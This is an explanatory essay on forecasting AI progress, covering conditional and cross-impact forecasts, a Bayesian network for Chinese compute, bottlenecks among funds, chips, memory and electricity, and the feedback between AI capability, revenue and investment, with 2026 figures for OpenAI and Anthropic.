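Suppose a law limiting the size of training runs has a 40 percent chance of passing. AI progress has a 70 percent chance of slowing down if the law passes and a 20 percent chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of a slowdown must then be 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40. Forecasters who have put it at 50 percent have contradicted themselves, though you can't tell from the equation which number is wrong. They could raise the chance of the law passing to 60 percent, or the chance of a slowdown under the law to 95 percent. These changes make different claims about the world, so having to choose between them is useful. If the forecasters had put the overall chance at 80 percent, changing the chance of the law passing wouldn't help, because 80 percent is higher than both conditional probabilities.

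The same numbers also give the probability in the other direction. Progress slows in 40 percent of all cases, and the law passes and progress slows in 28 percent. So if progress slows, there is a 70 percent chance (28 in 40) that the law passed. A technology analyst and a political analyst could each estimate the probability in one direction and compare the results.

Coherent probabilities can still be wrong, and conditional forecasts are hard to grade. If one forecast assumes the law passes and the other assumes it doesn't, only one of them can be checked against what happens. When the condition is very unlikely, almost all the effort goes into a forecast that will probably never be checked.

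Since every pair takes work, it helps to know which conditions are worth asking about. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, ranked conditions by their value of information, a measure of how far learning the answer is expected to move a forecast. The law in the example has a high value because its passage would raise the chance of a slowdown from 40 to 70 percent and its failure would lower it to 20 percent, an average change of 24 percentage points. An event with a 1 percent chance of happening that would raise the same forecast to 90 percent would move it by only about one point on average.

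McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, who are forecasters with outstanding records. From the interviews they wrote 75 questions whose answers would change the interviewees' estimates of the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Eight superforecasters then gave conditional forecasts. The questions that would resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on forecasting websites. One about revenue from deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, scored 1.68 percent of the maximum value, while a popular question about restrictions on compute scored 0.13 percent. Eight people's views on extinction are a weak guide to what matters for other AI forecasts. McCaslin and colleagues also thought the method too laborious for most topics.

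### Conditional forecasts from 2025 and 2026

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely a threefold acceleration was, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median specialist gave this a 20 percent chance and the median superforecaster 8 percent. When they were asked to assume that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the medians were 20.5 and 18 percent, so the gap between the groups narrowed from 12 percentage points to 2.5.

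The condition that AI succeeds on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, changed the forecasts little because many participants already expected this by 2027. The groups also still disagreed widely about how acceleration would affect society. For every extreme event they considered, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the specialists' median probability was above 18 percent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. Assuming a threefold acceleration did not close the gap.

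With 18 participants, these results are only suggestive. Medians also don't have to obey the equation for total probability, even if every participant's own answers do, so readers can't test a published set of medians for coherence as strictly as one person's forecasts.

A larger survey supports the idea that people disagree mostly about consequences. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) described forecasts of these effects as "unavoidably, joint forecasts" of what AI can do and how it spreads through the economy. To separate the two, they asked respondents for the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and then for forecasts of growth, employment and other quantities, both overall and for each scenario.

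The 69 economists in the survey gave rapid progress a 14 percent chance on average, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. Their median forecast for annual U.S. economic growth by 2050 was 2.5 percent overall and 3.5 percent if progress is rapid. These figures are consistent if growth in the other two scenarios averages about 2.3 percent, though this is a rough check because it combines medians with an average. An economist can therefore expect very capable AI to raise growth a great deal and still give an overall forecast close to the historical trend.

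Asking separate questions also helps identify why forecasters disagree. One economist might give rapid progress a 30 percent chance and expect 3 percent growth if it happens, while another gives it a 10 percent chance and expects 6 percent growth. Karger and colleagues found that most of the variation in forecasts came from different beliefs about the economic effects of highly capable AI, rather than about the pace of progress. Better technology forecasts would therefore not resolve most of the disagreement.

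This survey had no separate scenarios for finance or geopolitics. Economists mentioned chip shortages, energy supply and trade wars in their written explanations, but their forecasts average over these possibilities. This may be one reason their 80 percent range for growth after rapid progress was so wide, from 1 to 7 percent a year.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress, which the Forecasting Research Institute collected from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in May and June 2026. The median expert expected Americans to report $70 billion of cybercrime losses in 2031 if progress was rapid and $46 billion if it was slow. The median chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 5 percent with rapid progress and 1 percent with slow progress. The experts also gave a 50 percent chance that the United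 States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, but that figure covers slow and rapid progress together. An analyst would need a separate figure for each to combine it with a capability forecast.

Survey answers are sometimes mistaken for probabilities. An earlier LEAP report gave 23 percent for rapid progress by 2030, but the experts had predicted what share of the panel would later choose that scenario as the closest match. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* pointed this out in November 2025, and the institute corrected the wording. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate may still expect 23 percent of the panel to call it rapid, so the figure can't serve as P(B) in the equation above.

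### Cross-impact analysis

Single pairs are of limited use when a forecast includes many events that affect one another. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed cross-impact analysis for this purpose in 1966. It began as a card game called *Future*, in which a special die and the cards already played determined what happened next. In the computer version, the analysts

1. choose a set of events, usually between 10 and 40
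2. estimate the probability of each event
3. estimate, for every pair, how probable one event becomes if the other happens
4. check these numbers for contradictions and revise them
5. simulate the future many times, settling one event after another and adjusting the remaining probabilities after each, then count how often each combination occurs

The fourth step catches errors that experts easily overlook. Suppose that A has a 40 percent chance and B an 80 percent chance. The chance that both happen is at most 40 percent, because it can't exceed the chance of A, and at least 20 percent, because the two chances add up to 20 points more than 100. Dividing these limits by the chance of B puts P(A|B) between 25 and 50 percent. An expert who thinks that B makes A much more likely might well estimate P(A|B) at 60 percent, which is impossible given the other two estimates.

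A table of pairs can narrow a forecast considerably. In the example of progress, lending and trade, the separate probabilities allowed any figure from zero to 50 percent for all three together. If analysts know that each pair of conditions holds together in 41 percent of cases, the chance of all three must be between 32 and 41 percent.

Estimating how each event affects the probability of every other requires 90 conditional probabilities for ten events and 1,560 for 40, which is more than any expert can consider carefully. Intelligence analysts often use plus and minus signs instead of numbers. This is quicker and lets them include vaguer influences such as public opinion, but signs alone don't yield a probability.

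The table also shows that two events tend to occur together, but not why. If a war would hurt both lending and trade, the table will link lending to trade. Analysts who then use the table to simulate a banking crisis will find that the crisis disrupts trade, even if lending and trade have no effect on each other.

### A causal network for Chinese compute

A causal network, which is a kind of Bayesian network, represents the reasons for these links as arrows from causes to effects. For each variable, the forecaster estimates a probability for every combination of its direct causes and ignores the rest. The probability of a complete outcome is the product of these conditional probabilities:

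P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | its direct causes) × … × P(xₙ | its direct causes)

A full joint forecast for ten yes-or-no events needs 1,023 probabilities. If no event has more than two direct causes, a Bayesian network needs at most 40.

The small network below estimates the chance that Chinese laboratories will have "ample compute" at the end of 2027. "Ample" here means at least 15 percent of the world's AI compute, China's share in the scenario behind the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*. The network's structure and numbers are illustrative.

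| Variable | Direct causes | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| An American model makes a striking advance early in 2027 | None | 50% |
| The United States keeps tight export controls | The advance | 70% after an advance, 40% otherwise |
| Chinese factories produce many AI chips | Controls | 50% if controls are tight, 30% if loose |
| Chinese laboratories have ample compute | Controls and Chinese output | Loose controls: 90% with high output, 60% with low. Tight controls: 50% with high output, 10% with low |

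The arrow from controls to compute represents the worry behind one of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, in which China catches up with the help of American compute. The arrow from controls to Chinese output is based on the assumption that Beijing responds to tight controls with subsidies and orders for existing factories.

The overall chance of tight controls is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 55 percent. Under tight controls, the chance of ample compute is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 30 percent. Under loose controls, it is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 69 percent. The overall chance of ample compute is therefore 0.55 × 0.30 + 0.45 × 0.69, or about 48 percent.

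The network also links technology and politics. An American advance makes tight controls more likely, which lowers the chance of ample Chinese compute from 53 to 42 percent, even though no arrow connects the advance to Chinese compute directly. If an analyst left out the arrow from controls to Chinese output and used the average chance of high output in every case, tight controls would appear to reduce the chance of ample compute by 46 percentage points. Including that arrow, which represents Beijing's response, brings the reduction down to 39 points.

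Forecasters can see where more research would help by varying one probability at a time. If the chance of tight controls rises by 10 points, the final estimate falls by 3.9 points. The same increase in the chance of ample compute, given tight controls and low output, changes the estimate by only 2.8 points.

In a network, each extra yes-or-no cause doubles the number of probabilities the forecaster must estimate for the variable it affects, so a variable with five such causes needs 32. The arrows also can't form a loop, so if ample Chinese compute would lead Washington to tighten controls again, the forecaster has to add a second set of variables for the following year, and another for each year after that. The arrows are also assumptions, and the calculated probabilities will still be consistent with one another if an arrow is missing or points the wrong way.

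Even with the right arrows, a conditional probability doesn't measure the effect of an action. In this network, the chance of ample compute is 63.2 percent if analysts learn that Chinese chip output is high and 36.7 percent if they learn that it is low. That difference of 26.5 points understates the effect of raising output, because high output is partly a sign of tight controls, which reduce the supply of foreign chips. If Beijing set output regardless of what Washington did, the chance of ample compute would be 68 percent with high output and 32.5 percent with low, a difference of 35.5 points.

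Survey forecasts have the same ambiguity. LEAP's experts expected cybercrime losses in 2031 to be about 52 percent higher with rapid AI progress than with slow progress. Rapid progress probably also goes along with more investment in AI and more permissive governments, and both could affect cybercrime in other ways. A government that slowed AI down might therefore reduce losses by much less, or much more, than the forecast difference.

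## Bottlenecks that move between money, chips and electricity

Even a forecaster who has every probability right can misjudge how much computing power companies will have, because a data centre needs all of its inputs at once. It needs funds, processors, memory, electricity and permits in fairly fixed proportions, and a surplus of one can't make up for a lack of another. The scarcest input is the binding constraint, and it alone sets the total:

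usable compute = min(funds, chips, memory, electricity, permits)

The formula measures each input by the gigawatts of data centre it would support.

Suppose investors would pay for 10 gigawatts of data centers, chipmakers could equip 8 gigawatts, utilities could power 6, and nothing else was scarce. Companies would build 6 gigawatts. If utilities could power another 3, companies would build only 2 more before they ran out of chips.

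When electricity is the bottleneck, more money adds no capacity at first. Suppose investors have $400 billion, enough for 10 gigawatts at $40 billion each, but only 6 gigawatts of electricity are available. If their budget doubles to $800 billion, companies will bid against one another for the same sites with power, and the price of a gigawatt could rise to about $133 billion before they run out of money. Higher prices would eventually encourage someone to build power stations, but an analyst who converted dollars to capacity at the old price would already have counted 20 gigawatts.

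Shortages can also raise prices enough to make money the binding constraint, even if investors withdraw none of it. If more expensive memory raised the cost of a gigawatt from $40 billion to $80 billion, the original $400 billion would pay for 5 gigawatts instead of 10.

### Three correct forecasts and a wrong total

In the earlier example of a site with uncertain chips and grid power, averaging the two separately gave a forecast 20 percent too high. The error grows with more inputs. Suppose that funds, chips and electricity will each turn out to support either 5 or 10 gigawatts, with equal chances and independently of one another. Each averages 7.5. But all three reach 10 in only one case in eight, so the smallest of them averages

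7/8 × 5 + 1/8 × 10 = 5.6

Three analysts could each forecast 7.5 for a different input and be right on average, but using 7.5 as the forecast for the total would overestimate the average total by a third. With five such inputs, the average total falls to 5.2 and the overestimate grows to 45 percent.

The error disappears if the inputs always rise and fall together, because the smallest is then the same as the others. It also disappears if one input is much scarcer than the rest. For example, if electricity supports 5 or 10 gigawatts and every other input always supports at least 12, forecasting electricity is enough. The error is largest when several inputs are about equally scarce. Buyers tend to cause this because few of them will pay for chips they can't plug in.

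### Epoch AI's 2024 study of the limits

In August 2024, Epoch AI tried to identify the scarcest input in advance in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030*. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year. Six more years at that rate would produce a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times as many as OpenAI's GPT-4 used. For each of four limits, Epoch AI projected the supply in 2030, estimated how much of it a single developer could obtain, and calculated the largest training run this would allow.

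| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (operations) | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | One developer can draw 2 to 45 gigawatts from several American sites |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | Developers can train on the equivalent of 20 to 400 million of Nvidia's H100 chips |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | Images, audio and video add to the text on the web |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | Some steps of training have to follow one another, and each takes a minimum time |

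For its electricity estimate, Epoch AI started from Meta's Llama 3.1 model, whose training needed 27 megawatts. The run projected for 2030 would be 5,000 times larger. More efficient chips would cut the power needed by a factor of 4, less precise arithmetic by 2, and longer training by 3. That leaves a 200-fold increase in power, to about 6 gigawatts. The power supply of American data centres might grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts, of which 60 would go to other uses. A single developer might devote about a quarter of the remaining 30, or 8 gigawatts, to one run.

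Epoch AI concluded that 2 × 10²⁹ operations would likely be feasible, and that electricity would probably be the first limit, followed by chips. "Likely" may have been slightly generous. The figure is in the middle of the range for electricity on a logarithmic scale, which suggests about an even chance of having enough electricity. If the chances of having enough chips and enough data were each four in five, and all three were independent, the overall chance would be 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 32 percent. The chance may be higher, though, because Epoch AI called its supply estimates conservative and better chips would ease the limits on electricity and chips together.

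Epoch AI's larger omission was the decision to invest, which it left outside the study even though it noted that the hardware would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Shortages in its model could therefore limit quantities without raising other costs.

Two years later the physical estimates have held up well. Epoch AI expected production of AI chips to grow by 30 to 100 percent a year and new chips to get 44 percent faster each year, so the computing power sold would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. It actually grew about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI also expected single sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and by mid-2026 the largest known AI data centre already had about 1.1 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI. The largest known training run used 5 × 10²⁶ operations, somewhat below the 8 × 10²⁶ that the trend implied for August 2026, but outsiders can estimate the size of only some runs.

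Epoch AI was less accurate about which limit would bind first. In April 2025 it still expected developers to obtain the chips and capital they needed but run short of power by 2030, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. By late 2026 the most obvious shortage was memory. The 2024 study had listed high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory packed next to an AI processor, among the limits on chip production. It also noted that factories were making more HBM by making less DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. But AI servers need ordinary memory too, and the study didn't cover what would happen to its price.

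### Spending plans in late 2026

In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) counted over $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Their planned spending for the year rose from at least $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $740 billion in October. The annual total is approximate, partly because Microsoft's accounting year ends in June.

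For 2027, Bank of America expects the hyperscalers to spend up to $1.16 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). UBS's chief economist forecasts $1.75 trillion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, alone expects to spend more than $300 billion, and SpaceX, which owns the Colossus data centres, plans to raise its investment from $88 billion to $278 billion.

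Microsoft's capital spending in the third quarter was $45 billion instead of the planned $50 billion. UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives Microsoft's explanation that some of the firms that rent computing power to it had delivered late. Demand doesn't seem to have been the problem, since revenue from its cloud business grew 48 percent over the year. Low capital spending can result from a bottleneck, so it would be a mistake to lower an estimate of demand because of this shortfall.

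Money has also become tighter. Amazon, Google and Meta together spent $45 billion more in the quarter than their operations brought in, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary of a *Financial Times* report.

### How much of the growth is higher prices

Much of the growth in these totals, as in UBS's, comes from the price of memory. *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), an August report from the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, estimated that contract prices for server DRAM rose 64 percent in the second half of 2025 and would rise about 270 percent in 2026. It also estimated that memory would account for 47 percent of the big cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027, and that their total capex would grow by 98 percent in 2026 and 50 percent in 2027.

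These figures can be used to roughly separate price from quantity. If capex in 2025 was 100, it is 198 in 2026 and 297 in 2027. Memory accounts for 93 of the 2026 total and 202 of the 2027 total, which leaves 105 and 95 for everything else. Spending on everything except memory therefore falls by about 9 percent in 2027. UBS's breakdown shows a larger drop.

TrendForce's prices suggest that memory cost three to four times as much on average in 2026 as in 2025. At 2025 prices, the memory bought in 2026 would have cost between 23 and 31 instead of 93, and total capex would have grown by about 30 percent instead of 98 percent. Higher memory prices therefore accounted for around two thirds of the growth in spending.

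Higher prices account for an even larger share of capex growth in 2027. TrendForce expects the supply of server memory, including HBM, to grow by 27 percent. Buying that much more at 2026 prices would raise the memory bill from 93 to 118 and total capex from 198 to 213, or 8 percent. The other 42 percentage points of the 50 percent growth come from higher prices. This estimate could be off by several points because it assumes that flash storage follows the same pattern and that cloud companies' share of the supply stays constant.

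Gartner (2026), another research firm, forecast the same split across the whole chip industry. It expected memory chip revenue to rise from $220 billion in 2025 to $837 billion in 2026, and revenue from all other chips to grow by 22 percent. Memory would account for more than four fifths of the increase in total chip sales.

Computing power has still kept growing. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a list of its findings, estimates that the world's AI compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, faster than spending. Newer chips do more work per dollar. For example, the number of Google AI chips shipped through its supplier Broadcom rose 65 percent between the second and third quarters, while their combined computing power doubled. Companies also changed what they bought. Microsoft, for instance, raised the share of its capex that goes to short-lived assets such as chips from 50 to 75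 percent in a year.

Forecasters who correct capex for memory prices but ignore improvements in chips will therefore forecast too little compute. Chip shipments are a better starting point. Epoch AI sees signs in the shipment data that growth may have slowed further since 2024, but these signs are not statistically significant.

### Electricity and the Texas pause

A memory shortage quickly raises prices. An electricity shortage often appears as a queue for grid connections, which is much harder to interpret. In Texas, the queue of large users had reached 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, reports that the head of the state's utility commission expected much of this load never to arrive. Because some developers apply for several sites but intend to build on one, the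 queue's length is a poor measure of how much they will build, though a long queue is still evidence of scarcity.

On 3 August 2026 Texas governor Greg Abbott paused large new connections to the grid and ordered an audit of data centres. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texan grid, could only stop connections of 75 megawatts or more, so smaller sites and those with their own power plants could go ahead, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers* (2026). On 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing air and water permits for data centres. Developers may need these permits to build their own power plants, so the second order could close the main way around the first.

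The regulator resumed normal reviews on 16 November, before ERCOT had finished its audit, and apparently gave its first permit to a $24 billion SpaceX project. By then, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, Abbott had lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators passed new laws. The audit was due by 10 December, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Hinojosa takes office in January.

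An eight-week halt in permits matters little for a data centre that takes one to two years to build, but a moratorium that lasts until a legislature agrees on new rules could matter much more. *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (Walton, 2026) reports officials' warning that the pause could also affect ERCOT's long-term forecast of electricity demand.

### How quickly substitutes and new supply arrive

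Many economists would object that fixed proportions describe only the short run, because a high price leads buyers to use less of a scarce input and sellers to produce more of it. Douglas and Verstyuk's formula multiplies the inputs, so more of any one always raises output. If funds, chips and electricity had equal weights, doubling the funds would raise output by a factor of 2^(1/3), or 26 percent. With fixed proportions, doubling the funds adds nothing when chips or electricity are scarcer. The 26 percent figure becomes more realistic as buyers and sellers have time to adjust, so a forecaster needs to know how long adjustment takes.

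Buyers have adjusted within about a year. AI companies first took memory from other customers, and phone and PC shipments fell by about 20 percent, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* (2026). Chip designers can also use less memory. Nvidia was reportedly considering 8 layers of HBM instead of 12 in its Rubin Ultra chip, according to IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026). Each chip would have a third less memory, so the same amount could in theory supply 50 percent more chips, though each might do less work. Better use of existing hardware also helps. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

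Developers have also found a substitute for the grid in on-site power plants. In 2024 Epoch AI put the average wait to connect a new power plant to the American grid at five years and the time to build a transmission line at about ten, but found that gas and solar plants could be built in under two. A developer with a plant on site can avoid much of the wait if it can get permits and transformers, which took up to two years to be delivered. Kern found that the projects going ahead in Texas tended to have their own power.

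New memory supply has been slower to arrive. TrendForce (2025) warned in November that extra investment would barely raise DRAM output in 2026, because manufacturers had little room left in their factories and Micron's new American plant wouldn't open before 2027. The forecast was good. DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369 percent higher than a year earlier, while the research firm Counterpoint estimated that shipments rose only about 4 percent (possibly from the previous quarter). TrendForce expects new factories to add substantial supply in the second half of 2027, about two years after prices began rising sharply.

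DRAM contract prices rose by about 80 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and 40 percent in the third, and TrendForce now expects a rise of 15 to 20 percent in the fourth. The slowdown may not mean the shortage is ending, because nearly half of purchases fall under contracts with price caps, according to UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026). *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reports that industry sources expect supplies from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30 to 50 percent for two or three quarters. TrendForce expects shipments to keep growing, so the sources may be describing the supply left for customers other than the big cloud companies.

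### Finding the next constraint

A forecaster therefore has to find out which constraint binds now, which will bind next, and how long each takes to relax. In the example with 10, 8 and 6 gigawatts, suppose that power plants ordered today open in two years and a new chip factory in three, while funds grow steadily. These lead times are invented.

| Gigawatts supported | Now | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
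|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funds | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| Chips | 8 | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Electricity | 6 | 7 | 15 | 20 |
| Total built | 6 | 7 | 12 | 16 |
| Binding constraint | Electricity | Electricity | Chips | Funds |

Extending the first year's growth gives 9.5 gigawatts in year 3, far below the correct answer of 16. An electricity analyst who correctly predicts the new power plants, but assumes that electricity will still be the limit, gets 20 gigawatts. By year 3 the limit is money, which was the most plentiful input at the start.

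In late 2026, memory is the most likely binding constraint on the industry as a whole, since its price has multiplied while output has barely changed. In particular places, the constraint is grid connections and permits. Funding could become the constraint next, and sooner if memory prices keep rising, because each increase reduces how much equipment a given budget buys.

TrendForce's forecast for 2028 shows how one constraint can give way to another. UDN's *需求能見度低、供應鏈轉趨保守 集邦估DRAM合約價明年Q4反轉向下* (2026) reports that the firm's main scenario has DRAM prices falling from the first quarter of that year, partly because of new factories. TrendForce also thinks that data centre construction may slow because of electricity limits and stricter American policy after the midterm elections, and that Nvidia may lend less to smaller cloud companies. In a more pessimistic scenario, which includes tighter export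 controls, prices turn down in late 2027. Falling memory prices would then be a poor reason to forecast faster growth in compute, because they would partly result from companies being unable to power, finance or get permission to build data centres.

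## Feedback between capability, revenue and investment

In the last table, funds grew steadily whatever happened to the technology. Real investors look at what AI systems can do, and what customers pay for them, before they fund the next round of chips. This creates a feedback loop, a chain of effects that returns to its starting point and strengthens or weakens it. Epoch AI's case for extrapolation relied on this loop, in which better systems raise revenue and expectations, which attract investment to buy compute for still better systems.

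Part of the loop was visible at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026. According to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* report republished by Hindustan Times, sales surged after the company launched GPT-6 in September and then stalled, largely because its latest model, GPT-6.2, had a weak debut. AI companies often cite fast-growing revenue to justify heavy spending and high valuations, so stalled sales make it harder to raise money. OpenAI has recently reduced the size of its latest funding round and the valuation it was seeking.

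Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading of the prospectus that Anthropic published before selling shares to the public. The phrase refers to recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Success would shorten the feedback loop between capability, revenue and investment by bypassing customers and investors at first, though Anthropic would still have to pay for the compute.

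### When two leads sustain each other

Suppose a company leads its rivals in capability (x) and investment (y). On its own, each lead shrinks at a rate of 0.2 a year, with a half-life of ln 2 / 0.2, or about 3.5 years, because rivals copy the company's methods and raise money themselves. A technology specialist who ignores investment will forecast that the capability lead fades, and a financial specialist who ignores capability will forecast the same for the investment lead.

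Now let each lead feed the other with strength b:

dx/dt = −0.2x + by

dy/dt = −0.2y + bx

Adding the two equations gives the growth of the combined lead, and subtracting them gives the growth of the difference between the leads:

d(x + y)/dt = (b − 0.2)(x + y)

d(x − y)/dt = −(b + 0.2)(x − y)

If b is 0.9, the combined lead grows at a rate of 0.7 a year and doubles in about a year. The difference shrinks at a rate of 1.1 a year, so the two leads soon become almost equal and grow together. Both specialists measured the decay correctly but wrongly predicted that the leads would shrink. If b is only 0.1, they are right that the combined lead fades, but its half-life is 6.9 years instead of the 3.5 they expected.

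The threshold is b = 0.2, the decay rate. If the two links differ in strength, the lead grows when the product of their strengths exceeds the product of the decay rates, which is 0.04 here. The lead can therefore fade even if one link is strong. For example, if capability attracts investment with a strength of 0.9 but investment raises capability with a strength of only 0.02, the product is 0.018.

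A more careful specialist might hold the other lead at its current level instead of ignoring it. With b at 0.9 and both leads starting at 1, this method puts the capability lead at 3.2 after five years. The direction is right, but the full model gives 33. No real lead could keep growing at that pace, because chips, electricity or money would run out, so the equations describe only the early years of a loop. (A RAND model of two rival blocs uses the same mathematics.)

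Nobody has measured these strengths for AI. Past trends already reflect part of the loop, so the forecasters most likely to get the direction wrong are those who reason from the causes of decay, such as imitation, or who use data from before one of the links grew stronger.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

A forecaster needs good revenue figures to judge whether the loop is strengthening, but most of the available figures are provisional. American rules require audited annual accounts in a prospectus but allow unaudited interim accounts. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for 2025 and the first half of 2026. The third-quarter figures come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

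| Company and period | Revenue | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion | Annual accounts, subject to audit |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | Interim accounts, normally unaudited |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | About $17 billion | Unaudited |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | Unaudited, from an unnamed source |
| OpenAI, end of November 2026 | $50 billion a year | Unaudited run rate, from unnamed sources |

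OpenAI's run rate combines revenue from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 29 September, reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, later said it was close to $50 billion at the end of September, so the higher number was either wrong or a different measure. A forecaster who had used the higher number would have started about 40 percent too high.

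Quarterly accounts are more reliable but slower to show a change. If OpenAI's run rate stayed at $50 billion throughout the fourth quarter, its accounts would show revenue of $12.5 billion, 25 percent more than in the third, even though sales had stopped growing.

Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic left its run rate blank in the prospectus. Multiplying its third-quarter revenue by four gives about $68 billion, which brings the total for Anthropic and OpenAI to roughly $118 billion a year. The sum is approximate because Anthropic includes sales through cloud partners in its revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to the Russian news report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026).

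The two companies also depend on investors to very different degrees. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, while Anthropic lost $567 million, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Customers therefore covered almost all of Anthropic's operating costs but less than half of OpenAI's. At OpenAI, capability affects investment mostly through investors' expectations, which can change much faster than customers' habits.

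Operating losses are a better guide here than net losses. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains that $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge, recorded because the company had become more valuable and so owed more to investors whose holdings could convert into shares. Its spending on computing as a share of revenue fell from 201 percent to 55 percent within a year.

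### Sequoia's $600 billion question

In 2024 David Cahn, an investor at the venture capital firm Sequoia, asked whether AI revenue could ever justify AI investment. The calculation in Sequoia Capital's *AI’s $600B Question* is short:

required revenue = Nvidia's run rate × 2 × 2

Cahn doubled Nvidia's revenue because processors make up about half the cost of a data centre, and the rest goes on energy, buildings and generators. He doubled it again to give the companies that buy the computing power a gross margin of 50 percent. His answer of $600 billion implies that Nvidia was selling $150 billion of chips a year.

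He then estimated how much of this the industry might earn, allowing $10 billion a year of new AI revenue each for Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta, and $5 billion each for six other companies, a total of $70 billion. Adding a few more companies still left a shortfall of about $500 billion. OpenAI, which had most of the AI revenue outside the technology giants, was earning $3.4 billion a year.

Cahn gave no date by which the hole had to close, so his essay can't simply be judged right or wrong. He expected AI to create a huge amount of value but investors to lose money, because too many companies were selling the same computing power by the hour and new chips would quickly make old ones less valuable. He thought Nvidia's next chip would bring another shortage, followed by a reset once buyers had stockpiled enough processors.

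OpenAI's revenue has since grown about 15-fold. Anthropic's rose from $386 million in 2024 to an annual rate of about $68 billion by the third quarter of 2026. Together, the two companies now bring in about a fifth of Cahn's original $600 billion requirement. But in *AI’s $1.5T Question*, Cahn doubled forecasts of about $750 billion for hyperscalers' data centre spending in 2026 to get a new requirement of $1.5 trillion. By that standard, the two companies' revenue covers 8 percent of the requirement, up from less than 1 percent in 2024, while the gap in dollars has more than doubled.

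A forecaster in 2024 could have gone wrong by assuming that either investment or revenue would stay fixed. If investment had stayed at its 2024 level, revenue would now seem to be catching up quickly. A forecaster who held revenue fixed instead would find that the industry now needs nearly 400 times what OpenAI and Anthropic earned in 2024. Investment and revenue both grew, and each helped the other grow, because chips bought in 2024 and 2025 were used to build the models that customers now pay for.

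The time needed to close the gap depends heavily on how fast required revenue and actual revenue grow. If required revenue rises by 50 percent a year, the two companies' revenue would catch up in under four years if it tripled every year, but would take almost nine if it only doubled.

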